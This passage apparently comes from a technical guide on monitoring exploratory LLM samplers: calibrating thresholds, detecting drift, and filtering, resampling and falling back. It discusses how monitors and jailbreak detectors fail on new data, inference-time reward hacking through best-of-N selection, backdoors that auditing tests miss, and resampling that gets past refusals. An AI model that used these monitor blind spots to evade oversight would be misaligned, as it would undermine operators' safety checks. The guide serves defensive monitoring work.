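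The table holds recall constant to show the effect of false alarms alone, although stronger exploration may also change how easy harmful outputs are to detect. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate. In MOOD, halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% lowered the combined monitor's recall to 35.5%. With those figures, 26% of flags would be correct, but the monitor would miss 32 of the 50 harmful outputs. The guard alone had a recall of 33.7% at that setting, so the extra detectors added little.

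### Thresholds from other data

A monitor's published false-alarm rate may not hold for a new kind of text, even with an ordinary sampler. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that screen users' prompts for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 curated harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, based on the model's internal states, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model. Another, based on perplexity measured in windows, flagged between 12.2% and 17.4%. By their calculation, chance error from setting the threshold on so few prompts would rarely have pushed the rate above about 9%.

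Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the first detector's rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, the average share detected fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, so part of the earlier success had come from flagging far more than the intended 5%.

A threshold can also fail on new data after raising no false alarms on its calibration data. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), for each of two models, a text-similarity monitor flagged none of the 192 acceptable replies used to set its threshold. On new request templates and source formats, the same rule flagged 7.8% of acceptable replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the number of real problems detected from 11 of 19 to one.

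### Calibrating on accepted exploratory outputs

The threshold should therefore come from outputs that the exploratory sampler itself produced and that people or verifiers accepted. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, describe a simple rule of this kind for classifiers that screen emails for phishing. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ accepted examples, with higher scores more suspicious. A new output with score $s$ gets the value

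$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and the monitor flags it if $p \le \alpha$, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 500 accepted outputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, it flags an output when at most four of the 500 score as high. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 accepted outputs to flag anything.

If new acceptable outputs come from the same source as the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets. A particular set can be unlucky. With 500 independent outputs and no ties, there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds about 1.8%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more general bound for a threshold set to flag a share $q$ of $m$ safe examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate is no more than

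$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 500 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, this allows 7.1%. It is much looser because it has to hold for every possible threshold at once, so the exact calculation is the better guide to how much data to collect.

The rule controls false alarms but doesn't improve the score. When Bista and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate emails, it returned only 11 distinct values. An ordinary threshold aimed at 1% false alarms produced 4.0%, while their rule produced 0.8% but lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct values, recall fell to 56.4%. Averaging three ratings of each email, sampled at a nonzero temperature, gave 105 distinct values and a recall of 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. An operator who uses a language model to judge safety or coherence may also need to average several ratings.

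The following procedure applies this rule to an exploratory sampler.

1. Fix the generator, the sampler and the scoring models.
2. For each task and exploration strength, draw outputs at random and have people or a verifier judge them without seeing the monitor's scores.
3. Divide the accepted outputs into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all outputs from one prompt together, and put some kinds of prompt only in the test set.
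4. Choose the false-alarm rate from the number of flags that reviewers can handle.
5. Set the thresholds on the calibration set, separately for each task and strength.
6. Measure false alarms on the test set, and recall on the outputs that people or the verifier rejected.
7. Repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the sampler, the scoring models or the kind of prompts.

Random selection in the second step is essential. If the accepted outputs include only those that passed an earlier monitor, the most unusual acceptable ones are already missing. Setting a new 1% threshold on the remainder makes the monitor stricter, and repeating this every month would gradually remove the novelty the sampler is meant to produce.

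Separate thresholds for each strength matter because an average can hide a high false-alarm rate at the strongest setting. For example, rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 3.2% at four strengths average 1%. But separate thresholds take more work. Five tasks at four strengths, with 500 accepted outputs for each combination, require at least 10,000 judgements. To reduce that work, it is safer to offer fewer strengths than to pool several under one threshold.

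False alarms also add up across detectors. Three detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate each can together flag up to 3% of acceptable outputs. An operator can divide the total allowed rate among them, or combine their scores and set a single threshold. Perplexity needs two thresholds, so an allowed rate of 1% might be split into 0.5% at each end.

The test set shows whether the threshold works on outputs that weren't used to set it. With 1,000 accepted test outputs and a true flag rate of 1%, we would expect about 10 flags, give or take 3. If there are 40, the calibration set doesn't represent the test outputs, and the operator needs more varied calibration data and a new test set. Adjusting the threshold until the same test set passes would mean testing it on outputs used to set it. Estimates of recall are usually less precise because there are fewer bad outputs to test on. If the monitor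 catches 45% of 50 harmful examples, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points.

A familiarity detector becomes less useful as exploration gets stronger, even if it is recalibrated. In the 100-dimensional example, restoring a 1% false-alarm rate at $T=2$ means raising the threshold from 135.8 to 271.6. The old threshold would have flagged a harmful output with a squared distance of 200, but the new one misses it, because 200 is the average at $T=2$. At high exploration strengths, detection has to rely mainly on the guard model and the verifier.

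## Watching a whole run for drift

A threshold for single outputs can miss a change that affects all of them slightly. Suppose surprise follows a normal distribution and a monitor's threshold flags the most surprising 1% of outputs. If average surprise then rises by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags only 3.4%. Yet the averages of 500 outputs from before the change and 500 from after it would differ by about eight standard errors. Growing sameness is even harder to see one output at a time. If the share of metaphors for time that use a river rises from 40% to 80%, each metaphor is still as acceptable as before.

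*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares whole windows of incoming queries with ordinary traffic, because someone copying a model by sending it thousands of questions can make each one plausible. The same reasoning applies to outputs, which can each look plausible while the run as a whole drifts.

### A fixed panel and a frozen reference

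Live outputs can also change because users ask for different things. Hodge and colleagues call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. To separate such changes from changes in the system, an operator can send the same panel of prompts through the live system at regular intervals. The reference sample comes from panel runs made when the sampler passed its pre-deployment tests, and the operator never updates it.

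| Quantity to log | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Capped rate (outputs that reach the token limit) | Noise, loops, or wordier answers |
| Format failures | Broken text, or a new way of laying out answers |
| Mean surprise under the unmodified model | More improbable tokens if it rises, cooling or repetition if it falls |
| Refusal rate, separately for harmful and harmless prompts | Lost refusals, or needless ones |
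| Embedding distance from the reference sample | New ideas, topics or styles, good or bad |

The unmodified model should be a stored copy, because further training would change the surprise it assigns to the same text. With ESamp, each panel run should start with a fresh distiller, because the distiller keeps learning.

### Comparing two samples of embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning. To compare the embeddings of two samples, we can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, a function that gives a high value to similar pairs, such as $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ for embeddings $a$ and $b$. For a reference distribution $P$ and a new distribution $Q$, the squared discrepancy is

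$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. If pairs within the reference sample have an average similarity of 0.70, pairs within the new sample 0.72, and mixed pairs 0.66, the result is 0.70 + 0.72 − 1.32 = 0.10. If the two distributions were the same, it would be close to zero.

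A permutation test shows whether 0.10 could be due to chance. The program pools the samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "new", and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy of 0.10 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level. On a panel, the program should compare and shuffle outputs only within each prompt, so that differences between prompts don't hide the change.

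Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this method to check whether companies that host open-weight models serve them unaltered. Their kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, so it compares wording instead of meaning. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that had been compressed or watermarked. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each endpoint is one provider's service for one model).

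The kernel determines what the test can detect. A token-matching kernel detects paraphrases, while an embedding kernel may ignore them and detect new ideas. Plain cosine similarity is a poor choice because it compares only the average directions of the two samples. If half the outputs move one way and half move the opposite way, the average may not change. The kernel in the formula above can detect this kind of split.

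No version of the test shows whether a change is harmful. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the discrepancy and the difference in accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.392. Two versions of the same model had similar accuracies because both almost always failed, but the discrepancy between them was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. A sampler that finds better ideas will also raise the discrepancy. When the test gives an alarm, someone has to read the outputs, starting with those much more similar to the other new outputs than to the reference ones.

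Two copies of the same model can also show a large discrepancy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found this even with a reputable provider. An operator should therefore run the panel several times on an unchanged system before relying on the test, to see how much the results usually differ.

When each output is scored with a single number, such as surprise, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare two samples by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. *You've Changed* (2025) applies this test to features of text to detect altered models. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to agents' choice of tool on each prompt template. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour in the pooled sample. Its test allows for samples of very different sizes, which would be useful for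 comparing a large stored reference with a small daily panel.

### Cheaper checks on the model itself

If the panel's outputs change, the cause may be the model, the sampler or the software that serves them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the model: send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. This check detected small, deliberate changes to models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for an MMD test on text. Run hourly at GPT-4.1 prices, it would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

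They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method can't identify the cause of a change, and none of the providers they contacted explained one. It also uses probabilities from before the sampler alters them, so it would miss a fault in the sampler. If outputs change while these log-probabilities stay steady, the sampler is the likely cause. The alarm compares each day with the day before, so it is better suited to sudden changes than slow ones.

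For services that don't reveal log-probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time. The researchers sent up to five such prompts, three times a day each, to 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. These probes don't test the sampler at its working temperature, so they can supplement the panel but not replace it.

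Close calls are also informative at higher temperatures. Suppose a change to the system shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same small amount on every prompt. One output from a prompt that the model refuses half the time then gives about 25 times as much information about the shift as one from a prompt that it refuses 99% of the time. A panel should include both kinds of prompt, because a lost refusal often does the most harm on the clear-cut ones.

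### How many outputs a comparison needs

Suppose the capped rate is normally 2% and we want to notice if it doubles to 4%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

outputs, where $p_1 = 0.02$, $p_2 = 0.04$ and $\bar p = 0.03$. This comes to about 1,140 per group, or 114 prompts with ten outputs each. To tell 3% from 2% takes about 3,800 per group.

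The formula assumes independent outputs, which is reasonable for ordinary sampling if both groups use the same panel of prompts, although the result then applies only to those prompts. If the groups use different prompts, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$ for $m$ outputs per prompt with correlation $\rho$, because outputs from the same prompt tend to fail together. With ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 1,140 to about 2,200.

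### Looking at the results repeatedly

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. An operator who runs a new test every day on fresh outputs has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Adding each day's outputs to a growing sample and testing again raises the rate less, but ten equally spaced tests still bring it to about 19%.

A sequential test allows any number of looks. To test for a rise from a known baseline of 2% to 4%, start with the number 1. Multiply it by 2 for every capped output and by about 0.98 for every other output, and give an alarm if the product reaches 20. The factors show how much more probable each result is at 4% than at 2%:

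$$\frac{0.04}{0.02} = 2, \qquad \frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx 0.9796$$

If the rate is still 2%, each output multiplies the product's expected value by $0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1$, so the expected value stays the same however many outputs arrive. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The program has to use the exact fraction 0.96/0.98. If it rounded the fraction to 0.98, the expected value would grow by 0.04% per output, or by almost half over 1,000 outputs, and the 1-in-20 limit would no longer be guaranteed.

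If the true rate is 4%, the logarithm of the product rises by an average of

$$0.04 \ln 2 + 0.96 \ln \frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx 0.0079$$

per output. Reaching $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ therefore takes about 380 outputs on average, or about 410 if we allow for the last step usually overshooting 20. The waiting time varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 350.

Most of the reduction from 1,140 comes from treating the baseline as known and testing only for a rise. A fixed-size test that does both would need about 390 outputs for 80% power. The main benefit of the sequential test is that the operator can check after every output and stop early if the problem is severe. The test needs about 135 outputs at a true rate of 6% and about 3,800 at 3%. Below about 2.9%, the product tends to shrink, so the test may never raise an alarm.

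Independence matters even more here than in the fixed-size test. Five capped outputs in a row multiply the product by 32, enough to raise an alarm from the starting value. With ESamp, one poorly trained distiller could cause all five, so the test should treat each batch as a single result. If some prompts in a panel produce more capped outputs than others, the operator should check the product only after complete passes through the panel.

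The baseline also has to be accurate. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are capped, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate was 2.5% all along, the chance of an eventual false alarm is about 27%.

One solution is to keep the approved system running and send each prompt to both systems. The test uses only the pairs in which exactly one output is capped. If nothing has changed, that output is equally likely to come from either system. The test multiplies its running value by 4/3 when the capped output comes from the current system and by 2/3 when it comes from the approved one, which keeps the expected value at 1 without any estimate of the baseline. If the approved system caps 2% of outputs and the current one caps 4%, the running value takes about 860 prompts on average to reach an alarm threshold of 20.

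Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, extend this kind of paired test to scores between 0 and 1, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which differences in score to look for, and each new batch multiplies the product. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved each model at ten stages. With up to 2,000 samples per test, they detected even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of tests, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

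Their test also ignores differences smaller than a set tolerance. On their measure, changing the sampling parameters of a Llama 3 model moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038, while fine-tuning it to refuse less moved them by 0.076. An operator could set the tolerance to the distance between two approved settings. The test needs a reliable scoring function, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

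A long healthy period also makes sequential tests slow to detect a later change. After 5,000 outputs at the 2% baseline, the simple product is typically around $10^{-14}$. If the rate then doubled, the test would need about 4,400 more outputs to give an alarm. The operator can restart the product at 1 every month and raise the alarm level to 240, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% per year. A CUSUM chart, suggested as a possible improvement in the work on log-probability tracking, resets whenever the evidence for a change falls below its starting level. It reacts faster to late changes but will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so the operator should base its threshold on the acceptable time between false alarms.

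### When outputs return as seeds or training data

Some novelty-seeking systems put accepted outputs back into the prompt as seeds for the next round. Suppose a system keeps the most novel 10% of outputs as seeds, and novelty scores follow a normal distribution. The seeds' average score is then 1.75 standard deviations above the average for all outputs. If a tenth of that advantage carries over to the next round, that round's average rises by 0.18 standard deviations. Comparing 100 outputs from each of the two rounds would detect this rise about 24% of the time, but after 20 such rounds the average would have risen by 3.5 standard deviations.

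If each round's accepted outputs replace the reference sample, the reference moves with the outputs and the total drift stays hidden. The operator therefore needs a fixed reference to measure how far the outputs have moved. Comparing each round with the previous one still shows how fast they are moving. The search is meant to produce some of this movement, so the operator should also track validity and harm rates at each distance from the fixed reference.

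The fixed panel can't detect this kind of drift. Its prompts contain no seeds and the model hasn't changed, so its results would stay the same even as the search drifted. So the operator also has to score a random sample of outputs from the search itself, including rejected ones.

Training on accepted outputs does change the model, so the panel can detect its effects. The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. Researchers usually track the entropy of the next-token distribution, which often falls when language models are trained this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of training a search agent, as rewards concentrated probability on answers that had already succeeded. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that entropy fell,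 but on most benchmarks it was not a reliable guide to performance.

Entropy can also rise until the model writes meaningless text, as *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that remedies for falling entropy can cause such a rise. The direction can even depend on clipping, a common training technique that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping the updates that discourage bad outputs raises entropy, while clipping those that encourage good outputs lowers it.

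*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports that entropy repeatedly rose and fell in agents learning to do simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required action format, then rose sharply. Successful and failed attempts had very similar internal representations, so training that made a failure less probable also made successes less probable. As the attempts became more varied, this interference weakened and entropy fell again, until the attempts were similar enough for the cycle to restart.

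During the rises in entropy, the agents repeated more sentences and more often chose product attributes that weren't on the web page. These faults often persisted after entropy fell. An attempt with repeated sentences could still end in the right answer, so the training rewarded the repetition along with the answer. In one run, a one-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after a rise, and its reward fell to zero. An extra training objective that separates the representations of successful and failed attempts made the cycles milder and reduced repetition.

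This is the clearest evidence here that a feedback loop can preserve degenerate text, although the training rewarded task success rather than novelty. Monitoring entropy alone would not have revealed the damage, because entropy returned to low values while the repetition remained. Checking only the final answer would not have revealed it either. An operator should run the panel on every saved version of the model and count repeated sentences and invented details separately from the reward.

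### The 2025 serving faults

Improbable tokens can also appear when nobody has changed the model or the temperature. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One began on 25 August, when the company deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

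Another fault arose when an attempt to improve the sampling code exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search sometimes dropped the most probable token. The bug depended on details such as the batch size and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The remaining fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing.

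Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments, but its evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a stray character might not change the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

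Average scores are poor at detecting faults like these. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and lowers the success rate on them from 90% to 60%. The overall success rate falls by only 0.24 points, and a test with 80% power would need about 250,000 outputs per group to detect the drop. If the fault also put a Thai character into every affected answer, searching 375 answers for unexpected characters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

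A panel's requests should follow the same routes as real users' requests and reach every type of hardware at different times of day. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, and a panel sent through one connection might have reached only healthy machines. A separate copy of the model, on other hardware, should calculate the surprise, because a faulty server that gives a Thai character a high probability could log it as an ordinary token. In a novelty-seeking system, reviewers may also mistake such a character for deliberate variety, so an automatic check is more important there.

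## Filtering, resampling and falling back

When a monitor flags an output, the system needs a rule for what to do next. The options below are ordered from the lightest intervention to the heaviest.

| Action | Failure it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the exploration strength at risky tokens | Errors that start at identifiable points, such as a number in a calculation | Less variety, and a classifier to train |
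| Stop and resample | Broken or invalid outputs | Extra draws, and some lost novelty |
| Return the ordinary output | Prompts that the model would refuse, or a run of failed draws | No novelty for that request |
| Abstain | Errors that do more harm than a missing answer | Requests that get no answer |
| Send to a person | Serious or ambiguous flags | Reviewers' time, and delay |

Resampling can be dangerous when the model should refuse, because a program that discards repeated refusals may keep sampling until a harmful answer gets past the guard model. A refusal should therefore end sampling for that prompt. Refusal-gated decoding reduces this risk.

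### Exploring less at risky tokens

Selective sampling is the name that Troshin and colleagues give to their method of switching to greedy decoding at risky tokens. They define the risk of sampling after a partial text $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[R([x, v])\right]$$

where $R(x)$ is 1 if greedy decoding from $x$ reaches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is the next token, drawn from the sampler's distribution $p$. The risk is the accuracy lost by sampling that one token. In the problem about sports gear, the model gave 68% of the probability to 20, which led to the correct total, and 32% to 30, which didn't. The risk there is 0.32 at $T=1$ and 0.44 at $T=3$.

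Troshin and colleagues trained the classifier that predicts this risk by trying the eight most probable tokens at each position, and about 500 training prompts were enough.

They then varied the temperature and plotted accuracy against the variety of the correct answers. The area under this curve is larger when a method keeps both high. All the results in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Area, min-p | Area, selective sampling | Greedy tokens, T = 1 | Greedy tokens, T = 3 |
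|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.42 | 2% | 17% |
| GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.47 | 10% | 20% |
| Prealgebra problems | 0.25 | 0.30 | 37% | 44% |

The paper labels the last two columns as percentages, but the values, 0.02 to 0.44, are presumably fractions. The classifier intervenes more at high temperatures and on harder problems. A classifier trained on prealgebra also beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic, so it learned something that transfers between mathematical tasks. Switching to greedy decoding based on the entropy of the next-token distribution worked less well.

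The improvement was slight on multiple-choice questions about law, philosophy, history and psychology. Troshin and colleagues did not test stories or measure toxicity. Each language model also needs its own classifier. The labels may be biased against unusual solutions, because an unusual step counts as risky if greedy decoding can't finish the solution from there, even if a sampler sometimes could.

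### What a filter does to the distribution

Let $q(y)$ be the sampler's probability of producing output $y$, and let $a(y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted outputs then follow the distribution

$$q_{\text{acc}}(y) = \frac{q(y)\,a(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q(y)\,a(y)$$

The constant $Z$ is the share of draws that the filter accepts, so each accepted output takes $1/Z$ draws on average. A filter only changes the proportions of the sampler's outputs and can't add new ones.

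Suppose a sampler produces 1,000 outputs, and the filter rejects most of the bad ones but also rejects novel outputs more often than familiar ones:

| | Bad | Familiar and good | Novel and good | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn | 200 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Share rejected | 80% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Accepted | 40 | 450 | 210 | 700 |

The bad share falls from 20% to 5.7%, and each accepted output takes 1.43 draws on average. But the novel share of the good outputs falls from 37.5% to 31.8%, because the filter rejects novel good outputs more often than other good ones. These figures are invented, but real filters can also reject good outputs for being unusual. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard grading program for GSM8K that looks for the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number. It marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently.

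Diversity should be measured after filtering, because the filter can change which sampler yields more novel good outputs. For example, suppose a gentler sampler produces 200 novel good outputs per 1,000 draws and a stronger one produces 300. If the filter rejects 30% of the gentler sampler's novel outputs, 140 remain. If the stronger sampler's novel outputs are so unusual that the filter rejects 60% of them, only 120 remain.

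### How much resampling helps

If the program draws again whenever the filter rejects an output, the accepted outputs for a given prompt still follow $q_{\text{acc}}$. Extra draws make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make a passing output more likely to be good. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of returning a good output from $N$ draws when the program picks at random among those that pass:

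$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a draw passes and $a$ is the probability that it passes and is good. If every prompt had the rates in the table, $s$ would be 0.70 and $a$ would be 0.66. The probability of returning a good output would be 66% with one draw and 91.7% with three, and it could not exceed $a/s$, or 94.3%. After three draws, 2.7% of requests would have no accepted output.

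Filtering without a new attempt after a rejection can reduce the number of successes. Iyengar tested an agent that fixes software faults. With one attempt and no filter, it solved 32.5% of problems. When a language model rejected patches that it scored below 0.5, the agent's success rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct. The filter may still be worthwhile if a bad patch does more harm than no patch.

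Resampling takes less computation if the program stops early. If a text turns into noise at token 100 of a 1,000-token limit, stopping there saves most of the computation. If the program needs only one output, it can also stop drawing once one passes. Iyengar found that this used 5% to 25% less of the budget on programming problems, with about the same success rate.

### How selection finds the filter's blind spots

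The formula for $S_N$ applies to one prompt at a time, and bad outputs tend to cluster on certain prompts. Suppose a filter accepts 20% of bad outputs and 85% of good ones. Half the prompts are easy, and 5% of their draws are bad. The other half are hard, and 90% of their draws are bad. With one draw per prompt, 17.6% of the accepted outputs are bad. If the program keeps drawing until every prompt has an accepted output, that share rises to 34.6%, because hard prompts now supply half the accepted outputs instead of about a quarter, and 68% of the accepted outputs from hard prompts are bad.

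*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Human experts checked answers that had passed an automatic verifier. They judged 28% wrong on problems that took two attempts to produce a passing answer, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. A language-model judge marked only 6.7% to 12.6% wrong in the same groups, so checking the filter with another model could have hidden most of the problem. An operator should record how many attempts each accepted output took and be more suspicious of those that took many.

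Choosing the highest-scoring output makes flaws in the filter even more likely to affect the result. If one output in a thousand gets the top score because of a flaw, a program that keeps the best of ten will choose such an output about 1% of the time. With 100 candidates this rises to 9.5%, and with 1,000 to 63%.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. When they kept the highest-scoring of $N$ answers from a small Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by $N=512$. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

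The remedy reverses the novelty signal that ESamp uses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and the program subtracts the network's prediction error from each answer's score. This raised accuracy at $N=512$ to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error raised BigBench-Hard accuracy further, to 22.1%. But a novelty-seeking system can't simply penalise unfamiliar outputs, because it is meant to find them.

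Ranking accepted outputs by novelty has the opposite problem. In the example with 700 accepted outputs, suppose the 40 bad ones are the most novel. A program that keeps the most novel 5% will keep 35 outputs, all of them bad. Picking at random from the more novel half would lower the share of bad outputs to about 11%, which is still higher than the 5.7% among all accepted outputs.

Drawing fewer candidates also helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the true quality of the highest-scoring output changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, $N$, grows. An operator can therefore label outputs for quality at several values of $N$ and stop increasing it when quality starts to fall.

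Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that, for a third of them, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so accepted answers became slightly less reliable on average. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidates they raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

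A filter's error rates also depend on the generator. Iyengar found that the basic tests in HumanEval accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Changing the exploration strength could also change a filter's error rates, because it changes what the bad outputs look like.

### Falling back, abstaining and asking a person

Returning the ordinary output guarantees an answer but reduces novelty more than resampling does. Suppose the program in the 1,000-output example replaces the 300 rejected outputs with outputs generated at ordinary settings, of which 5% are bad and none are novel. Then 5.5% of the final outputs are bad, which is similar to the share with resampling, but only 22.2% of the good outputs are novel, compared with 31.8% with resampling. An operator should record how often the system falls back, because a high rate means that users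 are mostly getting ordinary outputs.

Whether to abstain depends on the harm that a bad output does. If a good output is worth 1 and a bad one costs $c$, returning an accepted output is better than returning nothing when

$$c < \frac{\text{good share}}{\text{bad share}}$$

The limit is 16.5 with 5.7% bad outputs, but only 0.47 on a hard prompt with 68% bad outputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, applied similar penalties to programming tasks. The best number of attempts was often under ten, even when computation was free, because programs that passed the tests on later attempts were more likely to contain errors the tests missed. For weak models, the best number could be zero if the harm from a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one. In such cases, switching to a stronger model may help more than resampling.

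Agreement between models can also determine when to abstain. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families answered each question. Answering only when all four agreed had these results:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, answering everything | Share answered when unanimous | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
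| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the panel answered 73% of all problems correctly when it answered every one, but only 49% when it answered only if the models were unanimous, so requiring unanimity withheld about a third of its correct answers. The AIME result covers only ten problems. Unanimous answers were much less reliable on GPQA (76.9% correct) and MMLU-Pro (70.2%), because the models made the same mistakes.

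This rule suits problems with one correct answer, because four models can reach the same answer by different and even novel routes. For open-ended work, requiring agreement would remove most of the novelty.

Human reviewers can recover some of the good outputs that automatic checks reject. In the 1,000-output example, the 300 rejected outputs include 160 bad ones, 50 familiar good ones and 90 novel good ones, so a reviewer would find a novel good output in about three of every ten rejections. Reviewing them may be worth the time when a new idea is valuable, such as in drug design, but not for routine requests.

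### Consensus sampling

Some harms are invisible in the output. An image can contain a hidden message, for example, and a long program can contain a planted security flaw that nobody can find by reading it. Consensus sampling, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output instead of inspecting the output itself. The operator chooses $k$ models, assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, $R$. The program then works as follows:

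1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
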